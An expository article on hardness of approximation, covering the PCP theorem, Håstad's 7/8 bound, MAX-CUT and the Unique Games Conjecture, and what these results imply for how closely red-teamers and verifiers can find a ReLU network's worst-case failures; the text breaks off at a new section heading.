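# Inapproximability and the search for a model's worst-case failures: what hardness of approximation implies for red-teaming and robustness evaluation

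## Worst-case inputs, approximation and gap problems

Hardness of approximation is a branch of computational complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computing time problems require. It deals with optimisation problems, where the goal is to find the best of a vast number of candidates. For some of these problems, no known fast algorithm finds the best candidate, but a fast algorithm can guarantee one nearly as good. For others, a proof shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation if P ≠ NP, an assumption explained below.

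Finding a machine-learning model's worst failure is also an optimisation problem. Developers and outside evaluators red-team models by deliberately searching for inputs that make a model fail, such as a slightly altered photograph that an image classifier mislabels or a prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. They want to know how bad the failures can get, but finding a bad input does not settle this, because an untried input may be worse. An approximation guarantee would limit how much worse the worst existing failure could be than the worst one found. Hardness of approximation is the theory of when such guarantees are possible.

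### Three searches on one small network

Most of the theorems about this search concern ReLU networks. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights $A$, a vector of biases $b$ and an activation function $f$. The layer turns an input $x$ into $f(Ax+b)$, and a network feeds each layer's output into the next. In a ReLU network, each unit adds a bias to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs either the result $z$ unchanged or $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, depending on the layer's activation function.

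Two units are enough for an example. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ range between 0 and 1, and let the network compute

$$s(x_1,x_2)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

At the input (0.6, 0.2), the first unit outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0, so the network returns 0.8. At (0.2, 0.6), the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4, so the network returns 0.4. We can treat $s$ as a failure score that is larger when the behaviour is worse.

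An evaluator can pose three different problems about this network. One is to maximise the failure score over the allowed inputs. The maximum is 2, at the worst-case input (1, 0).

Another is to start from an input that the model handles correctly and find the minimum distortion, the size of the smallest change that makes it fail. Suppose failure means a score of at least 1.5, the starting point is (0.5, 0.5), and the size of a change is the larger of the shifts in $x_1$ and $x_2$. A failing input needs $x_1-x_2\ge 0.75$, and the smallest change that achieves this raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$ by 0.375 each.

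The last problem is only to decide whether any allowed input fails. The answer is yes if the threshold is 1.5 and no if it is 2.5.

These problems are closely related. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, explain a classifier's output by the smallest change that flips it. They state the task both as a minimisation and as a yes/no question about whether a change of size at most $k$ flips the output. If the yes/no question is hard, so is the minimisation, because comparing the minimum with $k$ answers the question. Conversely, a method that answers the yes/no question can narrow down the minimum by bisection, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. It checks whether a failing input exists within distance $R$, lowers $R$ if one does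 or raises it if not, and repeats. Twenty such checks shrink the range of uncertainty about a millionfold. Bisection on the threshold finds the highest failure score in the same way.

All of this is easy with two units. Each unit is either on (its sum is positive) or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off the network is a linear function, which standard methods maximise quickly. Two units allow at most four patterns, while 300 allow up to $2^{300}$, about $2\times10^{90}$. Exact tools skip most of the patterns, but Weng and colleagues report that one such tool, Reluplex, could still take a few hours to check a single input to a network of 300 hidden units.

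Methods that need less computation give up the certainty. In the example, climbing uphill from (0.2, 0.6) ends at (0, 1), where every small allowed step lowers the score. The score there is 1, half the true maximum. Spot checks can also mislead. Bollig gives a network of three ReLU units with untidy weights, remarks that it is not clear what it computes, and evaluates it at three inputs. It returns 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). All three outputs are within 0.21 of the larger input, which suggests that the network approximates the maximum, but at (100, 0) it returns 107.9 instead of about 100.

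### What an evaluator would gain from an approximation factor

An approximation factor is a ratio between the value an algorithm finds and the true optimum, guaranteed on every instance. For the maximisation problem, an algorithm with factor $\alpha\le 1$ always returns an allowed input whose score is at least $\alpha$ times the maximum. If $\alpha$ is 1/2 and the algorithm returns a prompt with a failure score of 0.3, then no allowed prompt scores above 0.6. This is a certified bound, meaning a proved upper limit on the failure score. A search without this guarantee that found the same prompt would show only that the maximum is at least 0.3.

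An approximation factor is informative only for a score with a meaningful zero, such as a probability of harm or the share of rules violated. If the zero is arbitrary, the factor is close to meaningless. For example, if we add 100 to a score between 0 and 1, every input scores at least 100 and the maximum is at most 101, so an algorithm that returns any input at all achieves a factor of at least 0.99.

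For minimum distortion, an algorithm with approximation factor $c\ge 1$ returns a failing change at most $c$ times as large as the smallest one. If $c$ is 3 and the algorithm finds a failing change of size 6, every change smaller than 2 is safe. Weng and colleagues instead bound the minimum distortion from below. Their programs certify that no failing input lies within some radius $r$ of the starting point, and the approximation ratio is $r_0/r$, where $r_0$ is the true minimum distortion. If that ratio never exceeded a constant, whatever the size of the network, the certified radius would determine the minimum distortion to within that constant factor. They also consider a weaker guarantee, in which the ratio may grow with the number of units.

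A yes/no question has no value to approximate, so an approximate version has to relax which answers count as correct. Given a threshold $t$ and a factor $\alpha$, the algorithm must answer yes if some input scores at least $t$ and no if every input scores below $\alpha t$. If the maximum score falls between these levels, either answer is acceptable. A "no" still rules out failures at level $t$, but a "yes" shows only that some input scores at least $\alpha t$. If the maximum is guaranteed never to fall between the two levels, the task becomes a gap problem, in which the algorithm must distinguish instances with a high optimum from instances with a clearly lower one. Nearly all proofs of inapproximability use gap problems.

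A worst-case input is defined for one given model, but an approximation factor is worst-case in a further sense, because it must hold for every network, score and allowed set that the algorithm might receive. So a theorem that no fast algorithm achieves some factor shows that each fast algorithm misses it on some networks, and these may be networks that nobody would ever train.

### P, NP and reductions

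Complexity theorists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

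The standard example of a problem in NP is 3SAT. It concerns variables that are either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". For instance:

$$(x_1\lor x_2\lor x_3)\land(\lnot x_1\lor x_2\lor\lnot x_4)\land(\lnot x_2\lor\lnot x_3\lor x_4)$$

The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here, every clause is true when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_3$ is false, whatever the value of $x_4$. Checking an assignment takes one pass over the formula, but finding a satisfying one by brute force may mean trying all $2^n$ assignments of $n$ variables.

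A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another, so that solving the second solves the first. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. This problem is known as Clique, and 3SAT reduces to it. Given a formula with $m$ clauses, the reduction creates $3m$ users, one for each literal in each clause. Two users are friends if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as $x_2$ and $\lnot x_2$ would. A group of $m$ mutual friends then contains one literal from every clause, and because none of them contradict each other, they can all be set to true, which satisfies the formula. Conversely, a satisfying assignment makes at least one literal true in each clause, and choosing one true literal from each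 gives $m$ mutual friends. For the example formula there are nine users, and $x_1$ from the first clause, $x_2$ from the second and $\lnot x_3$ from the third form the group. A fast method for finding large groups of friends would therefore give a fast method for 3SAT.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that satisfiability problems of this kind are NP-hard. Because reductions can be chained, the translation above makes Clique NP-hard too. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates 3SAT into it rather than translating it into 3SAT.

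Weng and colleagues credit two earlier teams, led by Guy Katz and Aman Sinha, with showing that deciding whether a ReLU network has a failing input is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. The problem is in NP because running the model on a failing input is enough to prove that a failure exists. Nobody knows a comparably short way to prove the absence of failures that would work for every network.

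### Why exact hardness leaves approximation open

NP-hardness concerns finding the exact answer. For 3SAT, that means distinguishing a formula whose clauses can all be true together from one that always leaves at least one clause false. In a formula with a million clauses, the difference may be a single clause. An algorithm that always came within 0.1 per cent of the maximum number of clauses that can be true together could not reliably make this distinction. It would still be excellent for almost any other purpose, and the NP-hardness of 3SAT does not rule it out.

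Such algorithms exist for some NP-hard problems. In the knapsack problem, the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, and polynomial-time algorithms can get within 1 per cent, or any other fixed percentage, of the best value. In MAX-CUT, the goal is to divide a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Weng and colleagues mention it as a problem that is hard to solve exactly but has a simple algorithm with factor 0.5. Assigning each node by coin toss achieves this factor on average, because each link then has an even chance of running between the groups. In set cover, the goal is to pick the fewest sets that together contain every item, and the best factor gets worse with the logarithm of the number of items. All three problems are NP-hard to solve exactly, but they differ in how closely they can be approximated.

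Ruling out an approximation requires a stronger kind of translation, a gap-producing reduction, which turns yes and no answers into optima that differ by a fixed factor. The clique construction does not create such a gap, because the largest group of friends it produces from an unsatisfiable formula may well have $m-1$ members instead of $m$.

### The PCP theorem

The first general gap-producing reduction came from the PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Shmuel Safra, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved in two papers in 1992. In the form that matters here, there is a constant $\rho<1$ and a polynomial-time translation that turns any 3SAT formula $\varphi$ into another 3SAT formula $\psi$ such that:

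- if $\varphi$ is satisfiable, some assignment satisfies every clause of $\psi$;
- if $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, no assignment satisfies more than a share $\rho$ of the clauses of $\psi$.

In the output formula, either all the clauses can be satisfied together or at most a fraction $\rho$ of them can. Telling these two cases apart is as hard as 3SAT itself, so a polynomial-time algorithm that always approximated the maximum number of satisfiable clauses to within a factor better than $\rho$ would prove P = NP. The problem of finding this maximum is called MAX-3SAT.

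PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof", and the original form of the theorem is about checking proofs. An ordinary proof can be wrong in just one line, so a checker has to read all of it. By the PCP theorem, one can rewrite proofs so that a checker only has to toss a few coins, read a fixed number of bits at the positions the coins select, and accept or reject. A true statement then has a proof that always passes, while every purported proof of a false statement fails at least half the time.

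The step from checking to gaps is short. Each bit of the proof becomes a true/false variable. The number of coin tosses grows only with the logarithm of the input size, so there are polynomially many possible checks and one can list them all. Each check involves a fixed number of bits, so one can write it as some fixed number $K$ of three-literal clauses, with a few helper variables. If the statement is true, some assignment satisfies every clause. If it is false, every assignment fails at least half the checks, and each failed check contains at least one false clause, so at least a share $1/(2K)$ of all clauses is false. With $K=1{,}000$, that is one clause in 2,000. This gap is small, but it does not shrink as formulas grow.

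The original proof of the PCP theorem is notoriously difficult. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he gave up on fully understanding it, and he cites Irit Dinur's combinatorial proof as the most famous case of a better version arriving later. Dinur's argument builds the gap in rounds. It starts from a problem with $m$ constraints, where the best assignment for a "no" instance may violate only one. Each round roughly doubles the share of violated constraints while enlarging the instance by only a constant factor. After about $\log_2 m$ rounds, the share has reached a fixed constant and the instance is still of polynomial size.

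### Håstad's theorem and the coin-tossing algorithm

How large can the gap be? For MAX-3SAT the answer is known exactly, provided that each clause contains three different variables.

If each variable is set by a fair coin toss, a clause is false only when all three of its literals are false, which happens with probability 1/8, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A simple deterministic algorithm finds an assignment at least that good. It goes through the variables in turn, computes the expected number of true clauses under each of the two values with the remaining variables still random, and keeps the better value. The expectation never drops, so the final assignment satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses. Some formulas allow no more than that. For example, if a formula consists of all eight clauses on the same three variables, one for each pattern of negations,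 every assignment satisfies exactly seven of them.

Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that nothing fast can guarantee more. For every $\varepsilon>0$, however small, it is NP-hard to tell fully satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a share $7/8+\varepsilon$ of the clauses. Suppose that an algorithm had a factor $\alpha$ above 7/8. Choose $\varepsilon$ so that $7/8+\varepsilon<\alpha$ and run the algorithm on a formula $\psi$ with $m$ clauses from this gap problem:

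- if $\psi$ is fully satisfiable, the algorithm's assignment satisfies at least $\alpha m$ clauses, which is more than $(7/8+\varepsilon)m$;
- if $\psi$ is of the other kind, no assignment satisfies more than $(7/8+\varepsilon)m$ clauses, the algorithm's included.

Counting the true clauses decides the gap problem, and so P = NP.

Surprisingly, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better result than setting the variables by coin toss without looking at the formula. Even when some assignment satisfies every clause, a fast algorithm cannot be sure of satisfying more than 7/8 of them.

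Once one problem has a gap, ordinary reductions can transfer it to others. In the friendship construction, an assignment that satisfies $k$ clauses gives $k$ mutual friends, and a group of $k$ mutual friends gives an assignment that satisfies at least $k$ clauses. For Håstad's formulas, the largest such group therefore has either $m$ members or at most $(7/8+\varepsilon)m$, so the same limit on approximation applies to Clique. A ReLU network with the clauses built into its weights can replace the friendship graph.

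Many other limits of this type, though not Håstad's theorem, rested until recently on Subhash Khot's unproved Unique Games Conjecture. An OpenAI model proved it in a manuscript dated 23 September 2026, which the company released on 6 October. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists the proof among those formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) explains that, for a whole range of problems, the conjecture makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard technique that replaces yes/no choices with vectors. For MAX-CUT, the best-known case, Michel Goemans and David Williamson used the technique in the 1990s to reach a factor of about 0.878, which is now the proved limit for fast algorithms unless P = NP.

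### The status of P versus NP

All these limits are conditional on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to "Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture" in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. The article followed a pair of computer-checked proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI that settled an algebraic analogue of the problem. Whether those proofs bear on P versus NP is also open. Fortnow, writing the same day, was confident that P ≠ NP and did not expect to live to see a proof.

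The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, held that any algorithm for 3SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables, for some fixed $c>0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), runs in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ times a polynomial. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with another. OpenAI's running time is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial, so the refutation does not weaken NP-hardness results. Results that derive explicit running times from the hypothesis, including a corollary of Weng and colleagues on minimum distortion, now rest on a false premise, although their conclusions may still be true. The refutation has not made 3SAT faster to solve in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of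 ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any formula that would fit in a computer.

Settling P versus NP might change little for someone testing a model. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the instances people care about.

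## Carrying a constant-factor gap into a neural network

To carry the gap in Håstad's formulas into a neural network, a reduction must construct a network whose highest failure score depends on how many clauses can be true together. The first reductions from 3SAT to ReLU networks did not have this property because they only had to settle a yes/no question. It was enough for satisfiable formulas to reach a target score and unsatisfiable ones to fall short by any amount.

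### The first hardness proofs and their repair

Guy Katz's team, which built the exact tool Reluplex, published such a reduction in 2017. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the negation of $x$ becomes $1-x$. For a clause whose literals have the values $\ell_1,\ell_2,\ell_3$, the network computes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\ell_1-\ell_2-\ell_3),$$

which is 0 if all three literals are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network then adds up the clauses. On inputs of 0s and 1s, the total equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

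The reduction needs a check that rules out fractional inputs, because they can make an unsatisfiable formula count as satisfied. For example, no assignment satisfies the earlier formula made of all eight clauses on the same three variables. But at the input (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) every literal has the value 1/2, so the literals in each clause add up to 3/2 and every clause counts as true. For the check, Katz's team used the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+\varepsilon-1)$ with a small $\varepsilon$, and claimed that it lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$ only if $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1.

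Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this claim is wrong. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expression is 0 at $x=0.2$ and $x=0.5$. It lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$ for every allowed input, so the check excludes nothing, and the reduction as first published gives the wrong answer on the eight-clause formula. Sälzer and Lange replace the expression with $\mathrm{ReLU}(1/2-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1/2)-1/2$, which equals $|x-1/2|-1/2$ and is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz's team had meanwhile repaired the same step differently in a longer version of their paper.

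The other half of the proof, that the problem is in NP, also had a gap. A failing input proves that a failure exists, but this proof is short only if the input can be written with a reasonable number of digits, and Katz's team gave no bound on that number. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of on and off units as the short proof. Once the pattern is fixed, the conditions on the input are linear, and a standard result on linear programs guarantees a solution with few enough digits. The theorem, which was never in serious doubt, still holds.

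They also simplified the networks. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, one hidden layer and one output are enough:

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_i-\tfrac12\right|-\sum_{\text{clauses}}\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\ell_1-\ell_2-\ell_3).$$

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs. The first sum reaches $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second sum is then 0 only if every clause is true. So the maximum is $n/2$ if the formula is satisfiable and smaller if it is not. Real networks might not contain the particular weights in the proof, so Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard when all weights and biases come from three values (one negative, one positive and zero). That version needs eight layers.

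However, the maximum of $N$ does not measure how many clauses an assignment can satisfy. Suppose each of the eight clauses appears twice. Every assignment then leaves two clauses false, so every 0/1 input scores $3/2-2=-1/2$. At (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the literals in each clause add up to at least 1, so no clause subtracts from the score, which is $3\times 1/6=1/2$. With five copies of each clause, the 0/1 inputs fall to $-7/2$, but the fractional input still scores 1/2. Making a variable fractional lowers the score only once for that variable, but it can reduce the amount subtracted by every clause that contains it.

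### Four ReLUs per clause

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a construction that avoids this problem by penalizing fractional values in every clause. The construction has one hidden layer, with four ReLUs per clause.

Three of the four ReLUs are literal units. Each outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(\ell-1/2)$, where $\ell$ is the value of its literal, and has output weight 2/3. A true literal therefore adds $\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=\tfrac13$ to the score and a false one adds nothing. With these units alone, a clause with three true literals would count three times as much as a clause with one, although both clauses are true. The fourth ReLU, the overflow unit, subtracts the excess. It outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(L-1/3)$, where $L$ is the average of the three literal values, and has output weight $-1$.

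| True literals in the clause | Literal units add | Overflow unit subtracts | Clause's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A 0/1 input that leaves $u$ of the $m$ clauses false thus scores exactly $(m-u)/3$.

The weights and biases encode negations. For the clause $\lnot x_1\lor x_2\lor\lnot x_4$, the literal units are $\mathrm{ReLU}(1/2-x_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-1/2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1/2-x_4)$, and the overflow unit is $\mathrm{ReLU}((1-x_1+x_2-x_4)/3)$. The construction takes one pass over the formula and uses at most 14 weights and biases per clause. Each hidden unit has at most three inputs, and every weight is in $[-1,1]$.

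### Why fractional inputs never win

The formula $(m-u)/3$ gives the score only when every input is 0 or 1, but the evaluator searches over all values from 0 to 1. The maximum score is the same in both cases because rounding the inputs never lowers the score. To show this, we round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with 1/2 going up to 1, and compare a single clause's contribution before and after.

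If the rounded assignment makes the clause false, all three literals had values of at most 1/2 before rounding. The literal units then added nothing and the overflow unit could only subtract, so the clause contributed at most 0. After rounding, it contributes exactly 0.

If the rounded assignment makes the clause true, it contributes 1/3 after rounding, so it is enough to show that it contributed no more than 1/3 before. A literal with value $\ell$ never adds more than $\ell/3$. Up to $\ell=1/2$ it adds nothing, and above that it adds $(2\ell-1)/3$, which is at most $\ell/3$ because $\ell\le1$. The three literals together therefore add at most their average $L$. After the overflow unit subtracts its output, at most

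$$L-\mathrm{ReLU}(L-\tfrac13)=\min(L,\tfrac13)$$

remains, and this is never more than 1/3.

Adding up the clauses gives Soltanalian's identity for the network's score $g$:

$$\max_{x\in[0,1]^n} g(x)=\frac{m-u^*}{3},$$

where $u^*$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. His own proof adds up the whole formula at once. In that calculation, moving an input a distance $\delta$ away from 0 or 1 costs $\delta/3$ for every clause in which the variable occurs, and it gains back at most $\delta/3$ in each of those clauses that was false. The cost grows with the number of occurrences, which is what the simpler network $N$ lacked.

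He also checked the identity numerically on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses. He found $u^*$ by trying every assignment, then used an exact solver to maximise the corresponding networks, which had 72 to 188 ReLUs. The results agreed to within $10^{-14}$. Such a small check adds little to a complete proof, but it would have exposed a mistake like the one in the 2017 reduction.

The identity means that allowing a continuous range of inputs does not make the worst-case input easier to find. Any fractional input can be rounded to a 0/1 input that scores at least as high, and the best 0/1 input is an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

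### The eight-clause block

The formula with all eight clauses on three variables shows the gap at its smallest scale and gives a network with three inputs and 32 ReLUs. Every assignment makes exactly seven clauses true, so all eight corners of the input cube score 7/3, and by the identity no other input scores higher. The inputs that defeated the earlier constructions score lower, with 0 at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and $-4/3$ at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

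Soltanalian pairs this block with a satisfiable one of the same size. He replaces $x_1\lor x_2\lor x_3$, the only clause that is false when all three variables are false, with a second copy of one of the other clauses. The corner (0, 0, 0) then makes all eight clauses true, and the maximum rises to 8/3. If the repeated clause is $\lnot x_1\lor x_2\lor x_3$, the corner (1, 0, 0) makes both copies false and scores 2, while the other six corners still score 7/3. The average over the eight corners is 7/3 in both blocks.

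The two maxima differ by a factor of 7/8, but a gap alone does not make a problem hard. Anyone can tell these two networks apart by trying eight inputs. Combining $q$ copies of a block, each with its own inputs, gives a maximum of $7q/3$ or $8q/3$. This keeps the ratio at any size, but the problem stays easy because a searcher can maximise each copy separately. The difficulty in Håstad's formulas comes from clauses that share variables, so a change that makes one clause true may make others false.

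### No fast algorithm beats 7/8 on these networks

Håstad's gap now carries over directly. The reduction turns a formula with $m$ clauses from his gap problem into a network whose highest score is

- exactly $m/3$ if the formula is satisfiable;
- at most $(7/8+\varepsilon)\,m/3$ if no assignment satisfies more than a share $7/8+\varepsilon$ of the clauses.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm had an approximation factor $\alpha$ above 7/8 on networks of this type. If we chose $\varepsilon$ small enough that $7/8+\varepsilon<\alpha$, we could tell the two cases apart by the score of the input it returns, just as for the formulas themselves, so P would equal NP.

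With 600 clauses, the network built from a satisfiable formula has a highest score of 200. Soltanalian sets $\varepsilon$ to 1/40, so any assignment to the other kind of formula leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false, and that formula's network never scores above 180. He puts the failure threshold halfway between, at 190, because his main theorem, on adding noise to the weights, needs a margin on both sides. A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers the limit of 180 towards 175, and the problem remains NP-hard.

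The limit applies even to algorithms with full access to the weights, and to methods that report only a certified bound $U$ without producing an input. If $U$ were always at least the maximum and at most the maximum divided by $\alpha$, it would be at least $m/3$ for satisfiable formulas and less than $m/3$ for the others, so comparing $U$ with $m/3$ would again decide the gap problem. A randomised search that reached a factor above 7/8 with good probability would imply that fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP with a small chance of error (NP ⊆ BPP). This is weaker than P = NP, but most complexity theorists consider it about as unlikely.

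Random 0/1 inputs match the limit exactly, as random assignments do for formulas. They score $7m/24$ on average, and the maximum is at most $m/3$, so their average is at least $7/8$ of the maximum. In the 600-clause example, they average 175 for every formula.

An evaluator who can only query the model can reach this level too. The number of true clauses is a whole number with average $7m/8$, so an input below the average falls short by at least an eighth of a clause, while no input exceeds the average by more than $m/8$ clauses. The shortfalls and excesses must balance, so at least one 0/1 input in $m+1$ reaches the average. With 600 clauses, finding an input that scores 175 or more takes at most 601 random tries on average. Fixing the variables one at a time finds such an input deterministically, but it requires reading the clauses off the weights.

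The average score depends heavily on how the evaluator samples inputs. If each input is drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, instead of being set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, the literal units of a clause add 1/4 on average and the overflow unit subtracts 13/72, which leaves 5/72. The average score over 600 clauses is then about 42 instead of 175. Rounding the same samples to 0 or 1 brings the average back to 175.

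### Maximum cut as a sum of absolute differences

In the clause networks, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than coin tossing achieves on average. Complexity theorists describe 3SAT as approximation-resistant for this reason. Other networks with one hidden layer behave differently, and MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes to cut as many links as possible, supplies an example. Soltanalian notes that the network

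$$g_G(x)=\sum_{\{i,j\}}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-x_i)\big)=\sum_{\{i,j\}}|x_i-x_j|,$$

with one input per node and two ReLUs per link, has the size of the maximum cut as its highest score. On a 0/1 input, a link adds 1 if its ends lie in different groups and 0 otherwise.

Fractional inputs do not help here either, though for a different reason. With all but one input fixed, the score is a sum of V-shaped functions of the remaining input. Such a sum is convex, so moving that input to the better end of its range never lowers the score. Repeating this for each input in turn makes every input 0 or 1. Rounding all the inputs to the nearest whole number at once works for the clause networks but can fail here. For a single link with inputs 0.6 and 1, both inputs become 1 and the score falls from 0.4 to 0.

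Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) used an earlier version of this network to prove exact hardness in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They gave each link a weight, which could be negative, and showed that deciding whether any input makes the weighted sum positive is NP-complete. Because the network has no biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive arbitrarily close to the origin, and suitable biases can move the origin to any other point. Verification with one hidden layer and one output is thus hard for every set of allowed inputs that contains a ball, however small, so restricting the search to a narrow region does not make the problem easy in general.

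For the unweighted network, the Goemans–Williamson algorithm does much better than coin tossing, which achieves a factor of 0.5. It replaces each node's 0 or 1 with a unit vector, and each link contributes $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between its two vectors. This is 0 if the vectors coincide and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Semidefinite programming finds vectors that maximize the total, to any desired precision. The algorithm then cuts the space with a random plane through the origin and groups the nodes by which side their vectors fall on. The plane separates two vectors with probability $\theta/\pi$.

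A ring of five nodes is the smallest graph that shows the steps well. Its maximum cut has four links, because a full trip round the ring crosses between the two sides an even number of times. The semidefinite program places neighbouring vectors 144 degrees apart, which gives a total of about 4.52. A random plane separates each pair of neighbours with probability 144/180 = 0.8, so the average cut has four links, which is the maximum.

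In general the guaranteed factor is the smallest value of

$$\frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2}$$

over all angles. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, locate the minimum at $\cos\theta\approx-0.689$, an angle of about 134 degrees, where the ratio is about 0.878. Anyone who can read the links off the weights of a cut network can run this algorithm and obtain an input with at least that share of the highest score, on average over the random plane.

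### The Unique Games Conjecture and the optimal factor

For a long time, the known hardness of MAX-CUT did not match this algorithm's guarantee. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) lists approximating MAX-CUT to within a factor better than 16/17, or about 0.941, as NP-hard without any further conjecture. Between 0.878 and 0.941, no fast algorithm was known, and nobody could prove that none exists without assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002.

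A unique game consists of a graph, a set of $k$ colours and a rule for each link. Each rule pairs the colours at the link's two ends one-to-one, so choosing a colour at one end leaves exactly one acceptable colour at the other. The goal is to colour the nodes so that as many links as possible obey their rules. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by picking a node, trying each of its $k$ colours and following the rules outwards to all the nodes connected to it. This method stops working when even a small share of the rules must be broken, because following one of those rules can spread wrong colours through the rest of the graph.

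According to the conjecture, the problem then becomes hard. For all small positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some colouring obeys at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules from games in which no colouring obeys more than a share $\delta$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01, these shares are 99 per cent and 1 per cent.

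OpenAI's model proved this statement. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the company's October release, describes the result as a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT to unique games, for all fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2. The Lean proof covers the full statement in 475 files and includes a proof of the PCP theorem along the lines of Dinur's.

Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed in 2007 that the conjecture makes the Goemans–Williamson factor optimal. Their reduction produces graphs in which the largest cut contains either at least slightly less than 84.5 per cent of the links or at most slightly more than 74.2 per cent, a ratio of 0.878. If the conjecture is true, it is therefore NP-hard to tell whether the highest score of a cut network built from a graph with 1,000 links is about 844 or about 743, even when it is known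 to be one or the other.

The limit for MAX-CUT has a second proof that does not use unique games. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, lists a manuscript from the same release that derives the limit from older results on the PCP theorem. Aaronson quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked on the conjecture for years. She found the main proof nearly unreadable without an AI system's help, but pointed out that these direct proofs do not depend on it.

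So the optimal factor for cut networks is about 0.878, which is close to the 7/8 = 0.875 for clause networks only by coincidence. Random 0/1 inputs already achieve the best possible guarantee on clause networks, but on cut networks they guarantee only 0.5 on average, and an evaluator can raise that to about 0.878 by running the semidefinite program.

Both limits are for graphs and formulas in general, and they loosen slightly when each node has few links or each variable occurs in few clauses. Buhai and colleagues give an algorithm for graphs with at most $d$ links per node that beats the Goemans–Williamson factor by at least a constant times $1/(d\log d)$. They also prove that no fast algorithm can gain more, up to logarithmic factors. For 3SAT, they cite earlier work showing that the possible gain over coin tossing is larger, on the order of $1/\sqrt d$ when each variable occurs in at most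 $d$ clauses. The exact limit of 7/8 can therefore hold only for clause networks in which some inputs feed into many clauses.

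## When no approximation factor is possible

The limits of 7/8 and 0.878 hold for networks whose score is a plain sum over clauses or links. General networks are harder to approximate because they can process such a sum further, and a single extra ReLU is enough to rule out every approximation factor.

### Thresholding the score

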